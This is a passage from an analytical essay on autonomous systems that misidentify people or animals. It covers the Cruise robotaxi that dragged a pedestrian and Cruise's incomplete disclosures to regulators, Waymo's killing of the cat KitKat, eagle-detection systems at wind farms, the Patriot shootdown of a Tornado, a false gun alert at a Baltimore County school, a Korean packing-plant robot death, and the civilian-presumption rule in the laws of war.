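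Three separate errors led to the dragging. The software did not predict that another road user would collide with the woman, lost track of her after that collision, and misinterpreted its own collision with her.

### Two other people's collision

By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software was predicting paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding. According to Exponent, the planner checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the two might conflict with each other. Neither path led into the robotaxi's lane, so the car kept accelerating. It also moved slightly to the right within its lane.

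The robotaxi had sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was directly in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. That is debatable, since the rule tells drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian. He makes a stronger practical point that, although the prediction was correct, the extra speed left less time to respond when she came back into the lane.

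### The person the software lost

The robotaxi's software stopped tracking the woman while the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, and from then on it recognised her only intermittently. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's had a long and accurate history of the pedestrian, but it could not link that history to her as she tumbled. It also could not infer that someone who disappears just after a car hits her a few feet away is probably still nearby. Koopman describes this as "forgetting" her.

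The car did not have to identify an object before trying to avoid it, and that part of the design worked. The software detected that something was occupying the road ahead, predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and then braked without a reliable label for the object. Koopman attributes this to a presumption that an unidentified obstacle might be a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a vehicle body for protection. The legible parts of Exponent's report attribute the braking simply to the occupied space, and describe that presumption only in the rules for responding after a collision.

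The car braked so late that it slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to appear there would have had to respond instantly to avoid hitting her. Koopman concedes that a real system may need some time to respond, but says even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

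The software could have braked before she landed. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the braking deadline, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Cruise said in a blog post on the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her", and Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. If a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have stopped the car in time, so would a command at any point in the previous two seconds.

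### An impact in the wrong place

When the bumper touched the woman, a separate collision detection system had to locate the impact. It used poor tracking data from just before contact. The car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her at the side of the car.

The system ranked the supposed side impact as less severe, so the car made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get clear of traffic, instead of the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact. The changing label made no difference at this stage, Exponent explains, because the system treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user. Cruise's collision response could therefore tolerate a wrong label, but it still depended on an accurate estimate of the object's position.

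A map error also contributed. The robotaxi had stopped in the outermost lane, which should have met the requirement for that kind of stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis.

Pulling over was meant as a precaution, to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California's rules define this as a low-risk state that a driverless car resorts to when its system fails. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a live lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in their way. Koopman suspects that this criticism led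 Cruise to make its cars pull over at once, although this reason does not appear in the published reports. Pulling over reduces the danger from other traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car.

The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Its left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. By 5.8 seconds, the wheels' speeds differed so much that the software mistakenly registered a mechanical fault and stopped the car. This second error limited the harm, because the pull-over could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

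### Was the case too strange to foresee?

Cruise employees called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed it, and the chief executive described it as an extremely rare edge case. Koopman argues that it is "quite foreseeable" for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane.

A crash in the next lane often sends a car, a cyclist or debris into one's own, so the general hazard was foreseeable even though hardly anyone would have listed this exact sequence as a test case. A driver can know that slowing down is sensible without predicting where everything will land. Koopman makes the same argument about software. If a design team finds such trajectories too difficult to predict, it can have the car slow down whenever a nearby collision looks likely.

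Exponent defends the first impact differently, arguing that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allows a driver 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. Those times add up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But a car covers less ground while braking, and adding up the times leaves this out, as the NTSB's estimate for Tempe apparently also does. Based on the logged speeds, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. A driver at 17.6 mph who reacted in 2.0 seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and about 5 more while stopping, and so would have missed her. One who took much longer than 2.3 seconds would have hit her. The comparison is therefore closer than Exponent suggests. It is also a low standard for software that was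 already tracking both parties and does not need two seconds to react.

The defence does not excuse the dragging at all. People often end up under the cars that hit them, and the Nissan's driver played no part in the robotaxi's decision to move again. Exponent itself concludes that an alert, attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise had also foreseen that its cars would sometimes hit people, since it had written rules for what they should do afterwards. Those rules allowed a car to drive off after a side impact with a person. That would be dangerous even if the car had correctly identified a side impact, because a cyclist knocked down beside a car may be lying in front of its rear wheel.

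Smith objects that the crash has come to be summarized unfairly as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," which leaves out the human driver who hit the woman and fled. That is a fair complaint about who caused her injuries overall, but it does not make the decision to pull over any more reasonable.

### Safeguards that would have been enough

The simplest safeguard was for the car to wait until a person had checked the scene. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could see and hear through the car, and they connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them had seen her "flung onto hood" and another had seen the car already pulling over. If the car had needed their permission to move, they would probably have refused. That isn't certain, because the same centre first described the crash as a minor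 collision, and Quinn Emanuel could not interview those assistants. The safeguard would be more reliable if the assistant had to look at the side cameras and confirm that nobody was under or beside the car.

A car that waits blocks a lane, perhaps for a minute or two. After a collision with a person, waiting likely adds even less disruption, because the car usually has to stay put anyway. When emergency crews reached the robotaxi eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep it where it was.

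The software could also have held the car still without any human help. It had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, lost her, and then hit something that it was programmed to treat as a person. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. A rule like that needs a better memory rather than a better sensor, which is useful because the space beneath a car is hard to observe. (A Waymo robotaxi later killed a cat there.)

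Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would have felt the car run over something and could have stopped the car from moving again. A loud impact is much harder to miss than a pedestrian in the dark, the kind of hazard that the safety driver in the Tempe crash failed to notice.

Of these measures, only a driver or a planner that slowed down as the danger developed would have prevented the first impact. Cruise's remedy dealt only with what happened afterwards. On 7 November 2023, five weeks after the crash, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The quick repair suggests that Cruise could have added the safeguard before the crash, although the claim that the update would have worked is Cruise's own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle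 safety regulator, had been investigating whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closes that investigation without answering the question, citing the recall and the absence of any Cruise driverless software on public roads by then.

### What Cruise left out

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it in that day's meetings with state and federal regulators. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interfered with playback. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. In a declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), a staff member recalls Cruise saying by phone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

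The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, but says the dispute doesn't matter because Cruise never told the department what had happened. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order on driverless testing, the California DMV (2023) based the suspension on the car's movement with a person underneath it and Cruise's failure to disclose that movement.

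Financial penalties followed in 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. In September, NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million penalty because two written crash reports had omitted the dragging. In November, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission undercuts Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators.

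All three penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for the car's design. The woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work because of the time and resources required.

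## What happens when the one misread is an animal?

At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi pulled away from the kerb on 16th Street in San Francisco and ran over KitKat, a cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop there. He died soon afterwards. Two years earlier, a Cruise robotaxi in the same city had driven off with a woman underneath it, so engineers already knew that a car could lose track of someone beneath it. KitKat's death also raised a moral question, because people disagree about how much a car should do to avoid harming a cat.

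### Two accounts of KitKat's death

Three days later, Waymo said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that KitKat had been in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked under it. He was heading back towards the pavement when the right rear tyre hit him. Hardly any driver could have avoided him if he darted under the car as Waymo said, but seven seconds would have given the car ample time to detect him.

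The shop's security video supports the witnesses' accounts. According to Mission Local, it shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) identifies a woman crouching beside the car as Meg Brigman, who was trying to lure him out. He retreated further underneath, she stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off.

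Waymo had already given the federal regulator an account much like this one. Its crash report, filed in November and reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), describes a cat sitting partly under the car's front right corner while passengers boarded, and a pedestrian who appeared to reach for it. After the video came out in December, Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, told the Times that the company's first statement had left Brigman out to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. Barna's explanation does not account for the statement's claim that the cat arrived just as the car was leaving.

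### The space under the car

Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, argues that robotaxis lack object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of view. She told Mission Local that the car almost certainly detected KitKat in front of it, could not detect him underneath, and immediately lost track of him because such cars "don't have a memory".

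An outside expert made this judgement before the video came out and without access to the car's data. Taken literally, it is too strong, because tracking is a form of memory, and Cruise's software had a long tracking history of the woman its car later dragged. The Waymo seems to have lacked a rule that anything last seen going under the bumper is still there until the sensors detect it coming out.

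Waymo has answered only part of this criticism. Barna confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath and pointed out that human drivers cannot see under their cars either. Industry experts told Mission Local that sensors there would soon get too dirty to work. But a driver who sees a cat walk under the bumper knows it is there even after losing sight of it.

Barna also said that the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path, which suggests that the software treated Brigman only as an obstacle. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told the Times that the car probably could not tell that someone crouching and looking under it might signal a problem, which he thinks is hard for software. Keeping track of the cat should be easier. If the software had detected KitKat, the car could have waited for him to reappear or asked a remote worker to review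 the last half minute of video, even without understanding why someone was crouching beside it.

Goodall quotes a value of travel time of $13.30 an hour, so a 30-second wait costs two passengers about 22 cents in total. Even if only one such wait in a hundred saved an animal, each animal saved would cost about $22. This estimate leaves out delays to other traffic, and some cats would stay put much longer, but the cost could be much higher and still seem reasonable.

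Other collisions are harder to judge. On 30 November 2025, a Waymo hit and killed a small, unleashed dog in the city's Western Addition neighbourhood. Waymo's crash report, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, lists the car's speed as 20 mph and places the dog in the car's lane, but does not include when the software detected the dog or whether the car braked. KTVU quoted online posts by a passenger, who wrote that the car kept going while his family screamed and he tapped the screen for help. He thought a human driver might not have avoided the dog but would certainly have reacted to the bump and the screaming.

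A collision in May 2023 looks more like bad luck. According to Fortune (2023), a dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle towards the side of a Waymo travelling at about 23 mph, and the safety driver said they could not see it either.

### Eagles, ravens and needless stops

Crash reports leave out the animals that cars detected and avoided, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Better measurements come from wind farms, some of which use a camera system called IdentiFlight to stop turbines when an eagle approaches. The system identifies birds using both features such as size and colour and a neural network trained on images of known species.

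*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long test at a Californian wind farm. The system issued a stop order if it was more than 89% confident that a bird was an eagle and the bird was either very close to a turbine or within 60 seconds of reaching the blades. The orders were virtual, so the turbines kept turning. Biologists who did not know the software's answers identified the same birds from its images.

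The software recognised 77% of the eagle images and correctly rejected 85% of the others. But there were about 13 times as many other images, many of them of ravens, so only 29% of the images it labelled "eagle" showed an eagle. It issued 850 stop orders for eagles and 5,439 for other targets. The operators changed the system several times during the year, and the results show how the rates of both kinds of error changed.

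| Period | Eagle images missed | Other images taken for eagles | Stop orders a week for non-eagles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | 9% | 15% | 33 |
| Neural network added | 31% | 4% | 29 |
| Faulty seals cloud the lenses | 35% | 9% | 79 |
| Seals replaced; older method can overrule the network | 16% | 23% | 248 |
| Network upgraded; overruling removed | 10% | 16% | 272 |

Adding the neural network raised the share of all images that the software identified correctly from 85% to 94%. By that measure it was the best version of the year, but it missed more than three times as large a share of the eagle images as the original. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have chosen a version that was much worse at recognising eagles. (The weekly stop orders also depend on how many birds were flying near the turbines, so they are a less reliable comparison.)

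All the stop orders together, including the needless ones, came to about 355 hours across 21 turbines, or roughly 0.2% of the year. Real stops might have lasted longer, and they wear the machinery, but this seems a modest sacrifice for a protected species. The benefit was smaller than it might seem, however, because only 13 of the orders were for eagles that entered the space swept by the blades.

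It is less certain that stopping turbines prevents many deaths. *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) reported that IdentiFlight cut eagle deaths by 82% at one wind farm, compared with a neighbouring site. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) added newer data and again found a benefit, but called for tests at other sites. In *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, Huso and Dalthorp (2023) objected that the 2021 study compared an average over four years with a single year after activation and left out 7 of 42 reported deaths. Their corrected estimate was a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. The system probably saves some eagles, but data from one site are far too limited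 to support an estimate as precise as 82%.

Robotic lawn mowers have a more basic problem, because many barely detect animals at all. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. All of them had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, but only some caused injuries, so a mower's build could protect an animal that its sensors had missed. A more sensitive mower would presumably also stop for toys and clumps of grass, but the owner would lose only a little time. Owners can avoid most of this trade-off by mowing in daylight, since hedgehogs are active mainly at night.

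Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, which rely on cameras, ran only until 11 p.m. in early October 2026. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describing the problem as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Musk later called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and said that Tesla had solved its own problem, but gave no data, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers'* (Ghanamma, 2026), which reprints a Daily Mail article. Until someone publishes data to support that claim, shorter hours are the more convincing safeguard, although they deprive people of a service at night.

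Stopping for an animal can be riskier for a car on a busy road than for a turbine or a mower. In one crash report on Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo slowed and changed lanes for a dog, and the car behind hit the Waymo, whose passenger went to hospital with minor injuries.

### What a car owes an animal

In 2017, an ethics commission on automated and connected driving appointed by Germany's transport ministry issued guidelines that put human life first when a dangerous situation is unavoidable. They require the software to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. Few people would object to this when a car must hit either a dog or a child.

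The rule is less helpful when the risk to people is tiny. Almost any braking carries some chance of a rear-end collision, so if even the smallest risk to a person outweighed any harm to an animal, a car should hardly ever brake for a dog. It is more sensible to apply the rule only to real conflicts between an animal and a person's safety. KitKat's death involved no such conflict, because waiting for him would only have delayed the passengers.

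The commission's wording also groups animals with property, although animals can suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so an animal's pain matters as much as a similar amount of human pain. This does not make a cat's death as bad as a person's, and Singer allows that killing can be worse when the victim has plans for the future. Even someone who rejects equal consideration can think that saving an animal's life justifies a 30-second delay.

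The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* calls for a law requiring autonomous vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals. It draws on *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, a 2022 paper that Singer co-wrote, and maintains that the technology already exists. That may be true of cars with lidar, which can distinguish an animal from the road in the dark, but Musk's kittens suggest that not every fleet had the technology yet. A law that required cars to brake regardless of what was behind them would also endanger people. A better law would require braking when the road behind is clear, and would forbid a car to move off while an animal it has detected may still be underneath.

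Many defenders of robotaxis reply that human drivers kill far more animals, and in total they do. The Times puts the toll in San Francisco at hundreds of animals a year, and Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. If that estimate is for the United States, where people drive a little over three trillion miles a year, the rate is about 1.7 cats per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have hit about 450 cats over the 270 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Journalists have counted about 20 animals of all kinds in Waymo's crash reports.

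So Waymo's cars may well be safer for cats, but the comparison is very rough. The national estimate is uncertain, Waymo drives mostly in cities, and a car may run over a small animal without anyone reporting it. *The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, also warns that a handful of incidents is not statistically significant. Even a large safety advantage would not excuse leaving out a cheap check, especially since one software update could add it to all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars.

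### When the label decides who counts

The more a car favors people over animals, the more harm a wrong label can do. A crouching child is about as tall as a large dog, and a classifier might confuse the two in poor light.

Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for people but only 2 for animals, to protect whoever is behind. It is travelling at 20 mph when it detects a low shape 15 metres ahead, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "child" 0.3. If the shape is a child but the planner receives only the label "dog", the car brakes gently and hits the child at about 10 mph. Under the rule for people, it would have stopped in less than 6 metres. The designers ranked the child above the dog, as the German commission asks, but the car hits the child because they applied that ranking only to the most likely label.

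A car that braked as hard for animals as for people would not brake too gently for a person it mistook for an animal. This is one reason to give animals more protection, even if one thinks they have no moral importance. But such a car would also brake hard for every squirrel, which would put the people behind at some risk. A reasonable compromise is to brake more gently only when the software is almost certain that no person is there, provided that its probabilities are reliable enough.

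The eagle system uses the opposite default. Its threshold is 89%, so it issues no stop order for a bird it classifies as an eagle with 85% confidence. That may be tolerable when the bird might instead be a raven and stops cost money, but a car with the same rule for people would not stop for something it classified as a child with 85% confidence.

The car did not need to identify KitKat's species, because anything that has gone under a car and not come out is a reason to wait. His owner, Mike Zeidan, told KQED (2025), "That could have been a child in front."

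## What happens when a person is taken for a threat or a thing?

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco did harm by continuing to move as if nobody was in the way, when the cautious response would have been to brake or wait. Weapons, security systems and factory robots can also do harm by acting on a false identification. For these systems, caution usually means holding back. Holding back is dangerous when the threat is real, so the people who design and run these systems are tempted to treat a doubtful identification as certain.

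### The Tornado that matched a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

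The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the symbol on the crew's screen meant that a missile was coming straight for them. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among those it analysed. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began descending towards its base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

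Another criterion was the lack of a reply from the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system. A ground station sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. The battery interrogated the Tornado and got no answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board suspected that this was partly because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

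A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can break. The US military had reason to know this. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

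The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could not have known that, and if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. A human decided to fire, but the computer had already interpreted almost all the information the crew had.

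Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the task force examined, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. The batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US jet that had been classified as a ballistic missile. That is one mistaken firing for every 20,500 sorties, but on these figures friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets. A target classified as an anti-radiation missile was probably even more likely to be a friendly aircraft, since neither inquiry's summary mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles. The task force recognised that an operating procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

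*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The investigation blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification. The RAF Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules inadequate. Five of its eight contributory factors concern how the battery was set up, trained and run. The Board's account is more convincing because the broad criteria and weak rules could have endangered any other friendly aircraft whose transponder failed during a similar descent.

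Several of the proposed remedies would not have slowed the response to a real missile. The Board called for research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and for closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board called for a fix to Mode 4, protected corridors for returning aircraft and better data links between air defence systems. It also recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators also had better information, because a crew that saw the same symbol and had the same minute to decide would probably fire again.

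### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns ordered Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, to the ground outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. He was waiting for a lift home after football practice and had only a bag of crisps with him.

Baltimore County Public Schools used Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. When it finds a likely match, it sends an alert for trained safety staff to validate or cancel. The police should hear about the alert only if the staff validate it. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

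| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

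The reviewers corrected the software's error within two minutes, but the alert still led to force because it had also gone to people who were not supposed to act on it, including the principal. According to the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, which covered the state education inspector general's investigation, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. The investigators found that viewing the image this way on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation, which came in a separate text. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

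The claim also became stronger as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for someone to check, but by the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of an armed suspect. An unreviewed alert does not justify that description. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 required a call to the police.

Accounts differ on what the software took for a gun. A company spokesperson said the alert was caused by the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. The inspector general's report attributes it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers at the scene deciding that the image looked more like a bag than a weapon. If they had received the picture and the reviewers'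 decision before they arrived, they might have approached Allen without drawing their guns.

Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for humans to check. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the district had chosen to send unchecked alerts to people outside the review and had done little to make sure they understood their role. Officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training, but produced no attendance records. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages.

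The district could instead send alerts to principals only after the safety staff have validated them. In a real shooting, that might delay the warning by a minute or two, which could matter a great deal. Keeping the early warning but having a cancellation overwrite the original alert would be safer, because anyone who opened the link would see at once that the reviewers had withdrawn it. The police could also ask for the reviewers' decision before sending armed officers to a school in response to an alert.

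Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part, and he questioned whether the principal would have raised the alarm if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes a moving object and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Investigators would have to compare false alarms across groups to find out, and The Banner's account of their report mentions no such comparison. Testing the software also would not show whether race affected the principal's decision.

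Both the Patriot crew and the Baltimore reviewers were there to check a machine's identification. The reviewers did this better because they could look at the image, but their decision did not stop anyone else from acting on the alert.

### The worker and the box

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company. He was checking whether the robot's sensor worked, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Korea Times (2023), citing the news agency Yonhap and the police, reported that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified him as a box. News outlets around the world repeated that explanation.

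A day later, an unnamed police official told the Associated Press that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that security video indicated the man had moved near the robot while holding a box, which probably triggered it. If so, the sensor may have correctly detected a box, and the arm went to pick it up with no way to detect the man holding it. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, described the robot as a simple machine without advanced artificial intelligence.

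The second account is more plausible because it draws on video and on how the robot worked. But both come from the first days of the investigation, when police were still considering a technical defect, poor design and human error. It is well established that the robot killed him while he was inspecting it, but not that it misclassified him.

If the official was right, a more accurate box detector would not have saved the man, because the robot had no category for people. Factories usually keep people away from moving robots, for example with a fence whose gate cuts the power when someone opens it. This safeguard does not depend on the robot's perception. The published reports do not mention whether the plant had one or whether the inspection required the robot to be running. An accident during inspection was foreseeable. Kim notes that eight months earlier, another robot had seriously injured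 a worker who was examining it at a car parts factory in Gunsan.

### The rule for doubt in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 50(1), which contains this rule, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain other armed groups. The treaty forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

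The Patriot's computer counted the lack of a reply towards a hostile classification. Article 50(1) instead counts missing information in the person's favour, so an attacker needs positive evidence that someone is a lawful target. Cruise's rule that an unidentified object might be a vulnerable road user similarly made protection the default. Article 50(1) would not have protected the Tornado's crew, however, because they were combatants.

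The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. If the slightest doubt were enough, armies could hardly ever attack, because soldiers are rarely certain about anyone at a distance. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

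The United States has not ratified the Protocol. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to say that customary law, which binds all states, did not include such a presumption. A 2023 revision instead told commanders to presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

None of these texts gives a percentage. The tribunal's test seems the most workable because it allows some uncertainty but still requires evidence about the particular person. The British exception for protecting troops is understandable, but soldiers who feel threatened are especially likely to misjudge someone. The exception is much harder to justify when the machine that might come under fire has nobody in it.

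### Can a machine apply it?

Part of the rule is easy to program. A weapon could treat everyone as a civilian by default and hold fire unless its software gave "combatant" a probability above some very high threshold. Designers of weapons and cars both have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes when setting such a threshold. But a threshold also requires reliable probabilities, which are hard to get in war.

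Suppose a weapon's software correctly labels 95% of fighters and wrongly labels 2% of civilians as fighters. In a test on equal numbers of each, 98% of the people it labels as fighters are fighters. An army then uses it in a town with 20 fighters among 1,000 people. It correctly labels 19 of the fighters but also labels about 20 of the 980 civilians as fighters. The error rates are the same as in the test, and the software still labels about 98% of the townspeople correctly, but about half of those it labels as fighters are civilians. Relying on those labels to identify fighters would fail any reasonable reading of Article 50(1).

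The software could correct for this if it were given the proportion of fighters in the town, but an attacking army would seldom know that. Fighters would also try to look like civilians, and the error rates might change with clothing, weather or rubble.

Cameras also cannot always detect the facts that determine whether someone is a lawful target. Someone carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a police officer, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a robot might register only people running and weapons. Software has since become far better at describing scenes, so a machine would not necessarily miss these cues today.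 It is still much harder to show that it would interpret such scenes reliably during a battle, when an enemy may be trying to deceive it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers misidentify people too, often out of fear or exhaustion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot need not protect itself, so it can risk waiting until a target's identity is clear. This argument is strong for an expendable machine but weaker for a system like Patriot, which protects the people beside it. The ability to wait also doesn't help if the software detects no uncertainty. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, with no indication that the classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

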